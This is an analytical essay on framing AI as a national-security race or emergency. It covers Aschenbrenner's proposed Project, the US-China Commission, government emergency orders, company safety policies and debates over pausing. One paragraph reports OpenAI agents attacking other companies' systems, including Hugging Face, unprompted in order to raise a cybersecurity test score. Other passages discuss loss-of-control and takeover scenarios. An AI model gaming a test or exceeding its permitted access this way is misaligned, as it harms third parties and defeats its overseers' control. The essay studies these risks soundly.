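People can also frame the same technology as a security issue in two conflicting ways. If they see a rival country as a threat to their nation, the obvious response is to get ahead of it, but if they see the technology as a threat to humanity, the obvious response is for all countries to hold back. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared these framings in a 2023 thesis on ten dangers, including nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, he found that great powers usually failed to deal with a danger to everyone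 when they treated it as a contest between nations, but had at least partial success with the ozone hole, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner makes his case in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thought a lead of a few months might decide a war. He did not believe a startup could protect anything so valuable from Chinese spies, who could get a complete copy of a model by stealing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

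He also thought no chief executive should command such a system. By then AI would have replaced most of a company's staff, so an executive who wanted to overthrow the government would not need employees to cooperate. Governments already control weapons that could kill almost everyone, and courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept that power in check.

He rejected ordinary regulation because he thought there would be too little time for it. He expected AI to soon automate AI research and make a decade's progress in a year, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". Officials might then have to decide whether to delay the next system by three months because safety tests looked ambiguous, just as they learned from intelligence reports that China had stolen the weights. He compared this to "fighting a war", and doubted that safety standards would help if they took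 years to pass through a bureaucracy.

Aschenbrenner imagined the leading AI labs "voluntarily" merging (the quotation marks are his) and working with the government much as Boeing works with the Pentagon, without necessarily being nationalised. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Congress would provide trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner noted that neither Congress nor the vice-president had known about the original Manhattan Project. He thought the country should not repeat this, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders.

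Aschenbrenner wanted to set aside market competition, open research and slow rule-making but keep elected officials in charge. He could fairly reply to his critics that unelected executives at private companies were already making decisions of enormous public importance, and this is probably the best part of his case. Still, senators can vote to confirm a director but can't easily debate a programme whose details are secret. The scientists of 1945 also had official channels, but the petition they sent through them never reached the president.

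Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction that the project would happen whether people liked it or not. But he also called it "the only sane" option and argued that if it was inevitable, the government should start early. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such a forecast can help bring about what it predicts, especially when its readers include the officials whose behaviour it describes. It counts 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". The count is crude evidence, but it fits the essay's emphasis on beating China.

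It also finds Aschenbrenner's reasoning about time circular. He dismisses a pause in a few words, partly because there is a race. Yet he thinks AGI will require computing clusters so expensive that governments will have to help pay for them. If that is right, AGI might arrive much later without the crash programme, and the programme would create much of the urgency its supporters use to justify it.

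His forecast has been fairly accurate so far. He expected the mood in Washington to become sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the government became much more involved with AI companies in 2026. It had not merged the companies by the end of that year, but he had said this could take until 2028.

### What the Commission recommended and what it knew

The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends that Congress "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report puts this first among its ten most important recommendations. The commission, which Congress created, held six public hearings in 2024 and heard 59 expert witnesses. All 12 members voted to approve the report.

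The Commission asked for two special powers. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so the project would not depend on a new decision each year. The secretary of defence would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority under defence supply rules. Manufacturers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a hospital or university that had ordered the same chips might have to wait.

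The recommendation did not explain how anyone would control the resulting systems. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every area of thinking, but also said they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These are different goals, and the people running a programme would need to know which one they were pursuing.

The supporting chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), mostly described the United States as ahead, with leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Three American companies had 67% of the world's cloud-computing market, while China's three largest had about 8%.

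The chapter also gave good evidence that China wanted to catch up. The Chinese state had directed more than $150 billion to its chip industry since 2014, and a 2017 government plan aimed to make China a leader in AI by 2030. But a country could do all this to sell better products and modernise its army without trying to build AGI. The Commission's report mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to build it, and offered no evidence that China had started such a race.

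One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, so he had a stake in whether people believed this, as the Air Force did with the missile gap. Helberg may have believed what he said, and he may have known things he couldn't publish, because the Commission received classified briefings.

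That possibility makes the claim harder to check. The Commission's next report, in November 2025, called for a large programme in quantum technology. *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quotes its claim that the leader in quantum technology and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy. *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* (Lokmat Times) reports that another of its main recommendations, on the race in AI and other advanced technologies, was in a classified annex. Members of Congress with clearance could read it, but the public could not examine the evidence or learn what the Commission wanted done.

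### Why a rival might not wait

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against an American Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*. None of them was hostile to American power. Schmidt had run Google and advised the Pentagon, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a military contractor. They argued that the project would be too large to hide and that China would try to stop it. China could plant spies, corrupt the training of a model, hack a data centre's power supply or, if all else failed, bomb the building.

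They thought that the threat of sabotage might discourage every country from trying to dominate the others, much as the threat of retaliation discourages nuclear attack. Many analysts are unconvinced. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme, and that a nuclear power would hesitate to bomb another over something that looks harmless. They think attacks would become more likely if one country could see that its rival's AI was improving explosively.

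Katzke and Futerman (2024) developed the objection further in *The Manhattan Trap*. For the sake of argument, they accepted the racers' assumptions that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They then asked what a rational China would do if the United States started such a project.

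On those assumptions, the project would threaten China's survival as soon as China learned of it. China would have a reason to attack before the Americans finished, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this only in a few ways:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing assumes that it does.
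- The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres and huge numbers of chips.
- China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the United States could not be confident of winning.

Even if the United States avoided war, it would face two further dangers. First, it could lose control of the system, which would be as bad as losing the race, because a system able to defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too. To provide a decisive advantage, the system would also have to improve too quickly for other countries to keep up, which would leave little time for testing. Second, whoever controlled the system would gain power over other Americans as well as foreigners, so the project could destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend.

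This argument is clever because it uses the racers' own beliefs against them, but it overlooks that China might misunderstand superintelligence today and understand it perfectly in two years. Someone who expected that would want to use those two years. Aschenbrenner expected officials in both countries to recognize the importance of superintelligence gradually. Starting a race before the rival notices isn't contradictory, though the race becomes more dangerous as it succeeds.

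### What kind of contest is it?

Supporters of racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the right model is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. Some invented scores show the difference. They measure how good each outcome is for the United States, and China's position is the same in reverse:

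| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 4q to the United States, and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Holding back is better when q is above one half. An agreement with good inspections or evidence that China was not racing could raise q above that level.

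If the 3 becomes a 5, winning alone is better than shared restraint. Racing is then worth 1 + 4q, which is always more than the 4q from restraint, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the value of winning a race that nobody else is running. People who think the winner would probably keep control of superintelligence and use it well will set that value high, while those who expect a war, a machine out of control or a dictatorship will set it low.

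The two sides also disagree about inspections. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about the long run, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, concluded in *The most dangerous fiction* that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating it, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have other reasons for racing besides China.

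Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, saw no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. China did not seem to be talking or acting in public as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. In August 2025 its government had published a plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services, a goal it could pursue without wanting to build superintelligence first. The plan set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030.

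Chinese companies are more ambitious. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading AI lab, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. American companies say much the same. These statements show that firms in both countries are trying to build AGI, but not that the Chinese state has ordered a crash programme or thinks the first country to finish will rule the world.

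The American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 under certain conditions. Officials who believed that China was about to build a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let it buy the parts. They may have had commercial or diplomatic reasons, but Rendall and colleagues reasonably take the sales as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

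Nobody can rule out a secret Chinese project, but it would need many advanced chips, and the Commission's own evidence suggested that China was short of them. The public evidence points to a serious commercial and military rivalry, which is a good reason to protect American labs and watch China closely. That evidence is much weaker support for the claim that there is an emergency in which the United States must build superintelligence first. A declared American crash programme could create such an emergency by giving China a reason to start its own.

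### How supporters of a project reply

One reply is that China does not need to race if it can steal American models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" already penetrated all of America's leading labs, and that the government must therefore become involved. It draws on a year spent working out how a project might function, and it admits that securing one would not be easy. Espionage is a strong argument for better security and vetting. But security should come before speed, because if spies can already copy the best models, building more powerful ones quickly would also help China.

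Aschenbrenner's main reply to people who worry about safety is that "a healthy lead", unlike a lead of only a week, would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use some of the lead to make superintelligence safe. Washington could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

Whether a crash programme helps safety depends on how much sooner it brings superintelligence. If it lengthened the American lead from six months to twelve but brought superintelligence forward by two years, the United States would gain six months in which it could pause without losing its lead, but researchers everywhere would lose twenty-four months of safety work. Safety would benefit only if each extra month of lead were worth more than four of the lost months. Aschenbrenner might well accept this, because he expected automated researchers to do much of the safety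 work by then, but people were unsure whether they could trust those same systems.

Rendall and colleagues add that the plan leaves out some difficult steps. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then either frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable losses. An American leader would also have to want to use the lead to improve safety. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues think his administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people intended.

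People who feel they are in a race may also find it hard to stop when they are ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind, just as some people during the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Communist.

### What the government did

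Congress did not create the Commission's AGI programme, but the executive branch took several urgent steps. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed *Declaring a National Energy Emergency*. The order said that the electricity needed for "the next generation of technology" would soon make the country's energy problems much worse. Three days later he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the country would need to double its energy supply for AI, and that he would use emergency declarations to get power plants built quickly.

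The emergency shortened environmental review. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced that it would finish full environmental impact statements in roughly 28 days instead of the usual two years or so, and shorter assessments in about 14 days instead of up to a year. Local residents and conservation groups therefore had much less time to study a project and object. The order also directed agencies to use emergency procedures under endangered species and wetlands laws.

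Demand for electricity from data centres was growing fast. But the order's definition of energy left out wind and solar power, which are among the quickest sources to build, and the United States was already producing more oil than any country ever had. A government worried mainly about running short would have wanted every source it could get. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the Senate rejected an attempt to do so in February 2025. In the theory's terms, the president had found an audience that accepted his claim, although fifteen states did not accept it and sued in May.

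On 24 November 2025 Trump signed another order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy was to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, and show within 270 days that the platform worked on at least one scientific problem. This was mostly ordinary government work. The order did not set a goal of building AGI, depended on funding from Congress, and gave nobody the power to take over a company. The comparison helped make the effort sound important, but officials had little need to bypass normal procedures.

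Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. It reports that a June 2026 executive order asked companies to let the government see their best models up to 30 days before release. The order described this framework as voluntary and said it did not require a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

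A licensing system would normally begin with a law. An agency would then publish proposed rules, invite comments and defend the final version in court. Export-control law exempts the Commerce Department from most of this because Congress wanted it to act quickly against foreign threats. Officials applied that law to a model that an American company had already released, which let them skip both the debate in Congress and the public consultation. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was still refusing to release details of the testing framework.

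There may have been good reasons to act fast. If a model could help people make weapons or break into critical systems, waiting two years for a rule would be absurd. A short suspension is also fairly mild, since officials can reverse it if they were wrong. But outsiders can't judge whether this one was justified unless the government publishes its reasons, and companies can't follow a standard they haven't seen. The episode also weakens one argument for more drastic action, that no lawful authority could stop an AI company in time.

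### The emergency on the safety side

People who want to stop superintelligence also describe AI as an emergency. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

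Sanders makes an argument with the same structure as Aschenbrenner's, but about a different threat. He wants his audience to fear the technology and the companies building it more than they fear China. But his method is much less exceptional. A senator can't declare a legal emergency, as a president can, and his bill has to pass both houses and survive a possible veto. He is asking Congress to use its normal procedure for an unusually drastic purpose, and his opponents will have ample opportunity to argue against him.

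Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) raises a serious objection to the bill, arguing that it would cover systems that already exist. Emergency laws often have this problem because people who fear missing a danger tend to define it broadly. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave most current uses alone, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much AI help human researchers could use.

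Another objection is that an American ban would not bind China. If China is not racing, the United States has less need of a crash programme and more time to negotiate before it would lose its lead by pausing. If China is racing, a ban that applies only to Americans could give China the advantage, so supporters of a ban would need an agreement with China that inspectors could verify. Rendall and colleagues favour cooperation but doubt that restrictions could work indefinitely, and they think joint safety research is more likely to succeed.

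Critics of national securitization also have to apply their objections to their own proposals. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating AI as a matter of national survival closes down debate and concentrates power, yet it wants governments to treat AI as a threat to all humanity. It admits that whether this would also close down debate needs discussion, though it expects the effect to be weaker. A worldwide pause would need inspectors, penalties and officials who decide what counts as dangerous research, and those officials could make mistakes or abuse their power.

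Supporters of a pause can answer that a pause is easier to undo than a race. If the danger turns out to be exaggerated, governments can let the companies start again, having lost some years of medical and economic progress. They can't undo a war or regain control of a superintelligence. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for a pause than for a race, but a pause still needs to be justified, since much of the harm from delay would fall on people who are ill now, and temporary emergency powers often outlast the emergency. The energy emergency of 2025 shows how little a president needs to prove to claim such powers.

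## The AI companies' case for building what they fear

The people who run the leading AI companies often say that their technology could end in disaster, but they keep building it. Most of them argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it, so it is better for careful people to get there first. The argument is older than the race with China and was originally about another American company.

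### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would own the technology on the world's behalf, and the staff would get startup-like pay if the project succeeded. Musk thought this was worth discussing, and OpenAI launched that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

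Altman gave no evidence that Google would be worse, which is forgivable in a short email. But Google, the rival OpenAI wanted to beat, already employed DeepMind's founders, who also worried about dangerous AI and thought of themselves as the careful ones. They had asked for an ethics board as part of DeepMind's recent sale to Google.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought they could develop AI more safely. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 calls the company "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The document also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

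In November, Amodei (2026) repeated the founding argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so a careful company could reduce the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn’t exist". He has been less hopeful about restraint, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him describing a trap in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that it is very hard for civilisation to limit it at all.

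### When joining the race helps

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 20% if a rival does. By joining the race, the careful company raises its own chance of finishing first by 30 percentage points. That cuts the world's risk by 0.3 × 10, or three percentage points. But another well-funded competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the extra speed adds more than three points to the risk, joining increases the overall risk.

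Those 10% and 20% figures would be the company's own estimates of itself and its competitors. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI. Musk, who had left OpenAI, started a fourth company in 2023, also citing safety. Each may have had a point about the company before it, but the result was four companies in a race that all of them considered dangerous.

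Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices because staff and customers want them. He denies that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

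There is evidence for this. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made the same promise within hours. But in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it has a different plan, which is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for safety research, and then resume development. CA23 expects that lead, and so the pause, to last less than a month.

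Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls something like this "Plan C" and defends it as a fallback. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it amounts to the same plan as the crudest nationalism, because the argument for both is that AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate. He prefers methods such as open debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. A head start in AI helps whoever has it, whether or not they are right.

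This objection leaves open that Plan C is right for some companies. Police officers and bank robbers both carry guns, but they are not doing the same thing. However, the public can usually tell them apart and can dismiss a bad officer, while it has no comparable way to check which AI company deserves the lead. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he would much prefer a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

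### Promises that depended on rivals

A company that exists to stay ahead of careless rivals will find it hard to keep any promise that could let those rivals overtake it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published rules in 2023 about when they would hold a model back, and both later loosened them.

| Policy | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, scores "medium" or below | April 2025: OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
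| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023: "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety measures cannot keep up | February 2026: delay development if Anthropic leads the race and its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant |

OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that once a rival has given everyone access to a dangerous ability, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding it.

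That makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If a free model already explains how to make a weapon, a second model that explains it adds little. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because every powerful system that might escape its developers adds to the total risk, as with the twenty companies that each run a 1% risk. The clause also lets OpenAI judge whether its own conditions have been met. Sam Coggins and colleagues argued in a 2025 analysis that the framework as a whole does not guarantee any particular safety practice and leaves the chief executive free to release very dangerous systems.

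Anthropic widened the exceptions to its safety policy in stages. The 2023 version allowed it to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had to consult governments first. This was close to Walzer's supreme emergency. The October 2024 version covered any developer about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, which described ordinary competition. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

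Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued in the revised policy that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. In exchange, the company promised regular public reports on risk and more outside review. Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the change as a sign that Anthropic had gone into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping up with AI. He also worried that danger could now increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

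It is better for a company to withdraw a promise openly than to keep it on paper and break it. Still, the old rule applied when the company's safety work had fallen behind, and competition was the most likely reason for that to happen. The new rule is easy to avoid, because a company can always say that its lead is too small to use. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and its clause on rivals six months after Anthropic's, so companies seem to copy each other's exceptions as well as their good practices.

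### The people who die while we wait

Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats delay as the danger, whereas everyone discussed so far has treated speed as a danger that a larger one might excuse. Bostrom's earlier argument from astronomical stakes gave many people a reason for caution. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, nearly all of which a well-behaved superintelligence might cure. The paper therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

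In the simplest version of the model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence works, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they live about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the chance of failure, which is true for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33%.

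Few people want to choose between launching today and never launching, so the paper also models how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during each year of waiting. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth every year. A year's delay then lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch (2.5% of the 80%). These effects nearly balance, and the optimal wait in the model is only eight months. If research halves the risk each year, the optimal wait is 2.6 years. Very long delays are optimal only when the risk starts extremely high and falls slowly.

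This model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. A steady 1 in 40 annual chance of death gives an average of 40 years of remaining life, but most people alive today will die decades from now. By the paper's own daily figure, about 62 million people die each year, around 0.8% of the world's population. A year's delay would then lose only about 0.6 points in the example above while still removing two. The same reasoning would favour waiting for years instead of months.

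The paper considers only people who already exist, and says plainly that other factors also matter in deciding what to do. Overall, it recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before releasing it fully, so the AI companies could quote it to support either the speed or the pause.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom, who made his name defending future generations, would leave them out. He accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse, because Bostrom can answer critics of the recommendation by saying that he was only working out what follows from one perspective. Häggström thinks a philosopher is responsible for which half of a question he publishes first, particularly when the other half may come too late.

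Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent. In the surgical analogy the patient decides whether to accept the risk, but a few AI companies would be imposing it on eight billion people who have not agreed. He wants agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population, though not from everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in return for a very long life.

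Bostrom's defenders can correctly answer that people who are dying now have not agreed to a delay either, which is the best point on their side. A person with a fatal illness has a complaint against anyone who postpones a cure without good reason. But a delay leaves most people alive to change their minds, unlike a failed launch. Including future generations would also strengthen the case for caution considerably, since they lose everything if humanity dies out and very little if it waits ten years.

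### The companies ask for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training, and that Altman said AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt. Some OpenAI staff had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". According to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

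In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm at OpenAI might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wanted companies to let in outside evaluators, democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and all governments, including authoritarian ones, to coordinate.

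Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk also agreed. President Trump disagreed and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

This is an unusual emergency argument, because the executives used a frightening deadline to ask for more supervision. Some of what they wanted might break competition law, but Amodei said it would need the government's support and did not propose going ahead without it.

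The action that followed was small. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. He wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. In September he had written that "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. At 14 days per model, it would take 26 models to gain one year. A more substantial step was Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

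Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed six more generations of Claude before the point of no return and calculated that the promise would give humanity 84 more days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should accept any delay it can get, without waiting for its rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was more polite but also disappointed. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement, which Amodei's second essay barely discussed.

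### Should people who are worried leave?

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

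Alexander argued against this advice, which he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably will not happen. Without one, in his view, the world will depend on how careful the leading companies are, and they will be less careful if everyone who worries about safety has left. Some of the people who stay think the risk is serious themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

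Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for a pause to fail, but thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also thinks resignations work. Coxon's resignation certainly got attention. Berkowitz describes that week as the moment the debate over AI safety reached the general public, and names the resignation as a cause. Gao and Pachocki could reply that they called for a slowdown without leaving, and that colleagues may listen more to someone who still works with them.

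A researcher who stays at an AI company can improve its safety work, but also makes the company more respectable and may slowly adopt its assumptions. Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project intending to argue about the bomb later, and Ellison joined Alameda with scruples that she gradually lost. Those who stay would do well to write down what would make them leave and give a copy to a friend outside the company. Those who leave can do the same with their conditions for returning, since they might one day have good reasons to go back.

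### Why a bad motive does not refute an argument

Critics often answer the companies by pointing to their financial interests. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere, but observes that all his proposals would benefit his company and thinks his commercial ambitions come first.

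A speaker's motives affect how much weight to give their word, but they don't change evidence that other people can examine. A surgeon who earns money from every operation may still be right that a patient has appendicitis. The fee is a reason to want a second opinion, but it doesn't change the scan. Amodei's interests matter a lot if he says only that the danger is six months away, but much less if he describes an incident that outside investigators have studied.

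Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses this kind of evidence to defend the companies' warnings. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This convincingly answers people who think the warnings are a sales trick, but it supports only the claim that AI is dangerous. Whether these companies should therefore build it is a separate question, on which their executives are much less independent.

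Motivated reasoning is often sincere, so a speaker's sincerity is little evidence against it. Asking how the speaker would have reasoned if the facts had been different is more useful, and four tests can help. They suggest how much independent checking a conclusion needs, but they don't show that it is false.

### Income and status

We should expect any company to fail the test of whether it profits from its own conclusion. Anthropic earns money if people accept that careful companies must build AI. Even its restraint can be profitable, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced the 14-day limit. One reason, Fortune (2026) noted in January, is that many of the measures that make Anthropic's models safer also make them more reliable, which customers want. Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI said in September that it would delay selling its shares to the public,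 according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), and Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for the sake of its mission.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, include investors who profit from growth. Palihapitiya also has a professional interest, so his remark about Amodei's motives could apply to him too. Bostrom has no company to promote. He stands to live a very long time if he is right, but the people who disagree with him would benefit in the same way.

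Safety advocates have less of a financial motive, at least when they resign. Karpf mentions advertisements for junior staff at Anthropic that offer around $400,000 a year, so a researcher who leaves over safety may be giving up a fortune. But advocates also gain from alarm. Frightened donors give more to safety organisations, a writer who warns of disaster may gain readers, and a researcher who resigns dramatically can become famous. Advocates may also lose friends if they decide that the danger is exaggerated.

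### Would the opposite evidence have changed the conclusion?

We learn almost nothing from a person's conclusion if they would have reached it whatever the facts were. Suppose an executive would defend building AI 95% of the time if it was wise and 90% of the time if it was not. Hearing that defence should raise an undecided listener's confidence that building AI is wise only from 50% to about 51%.

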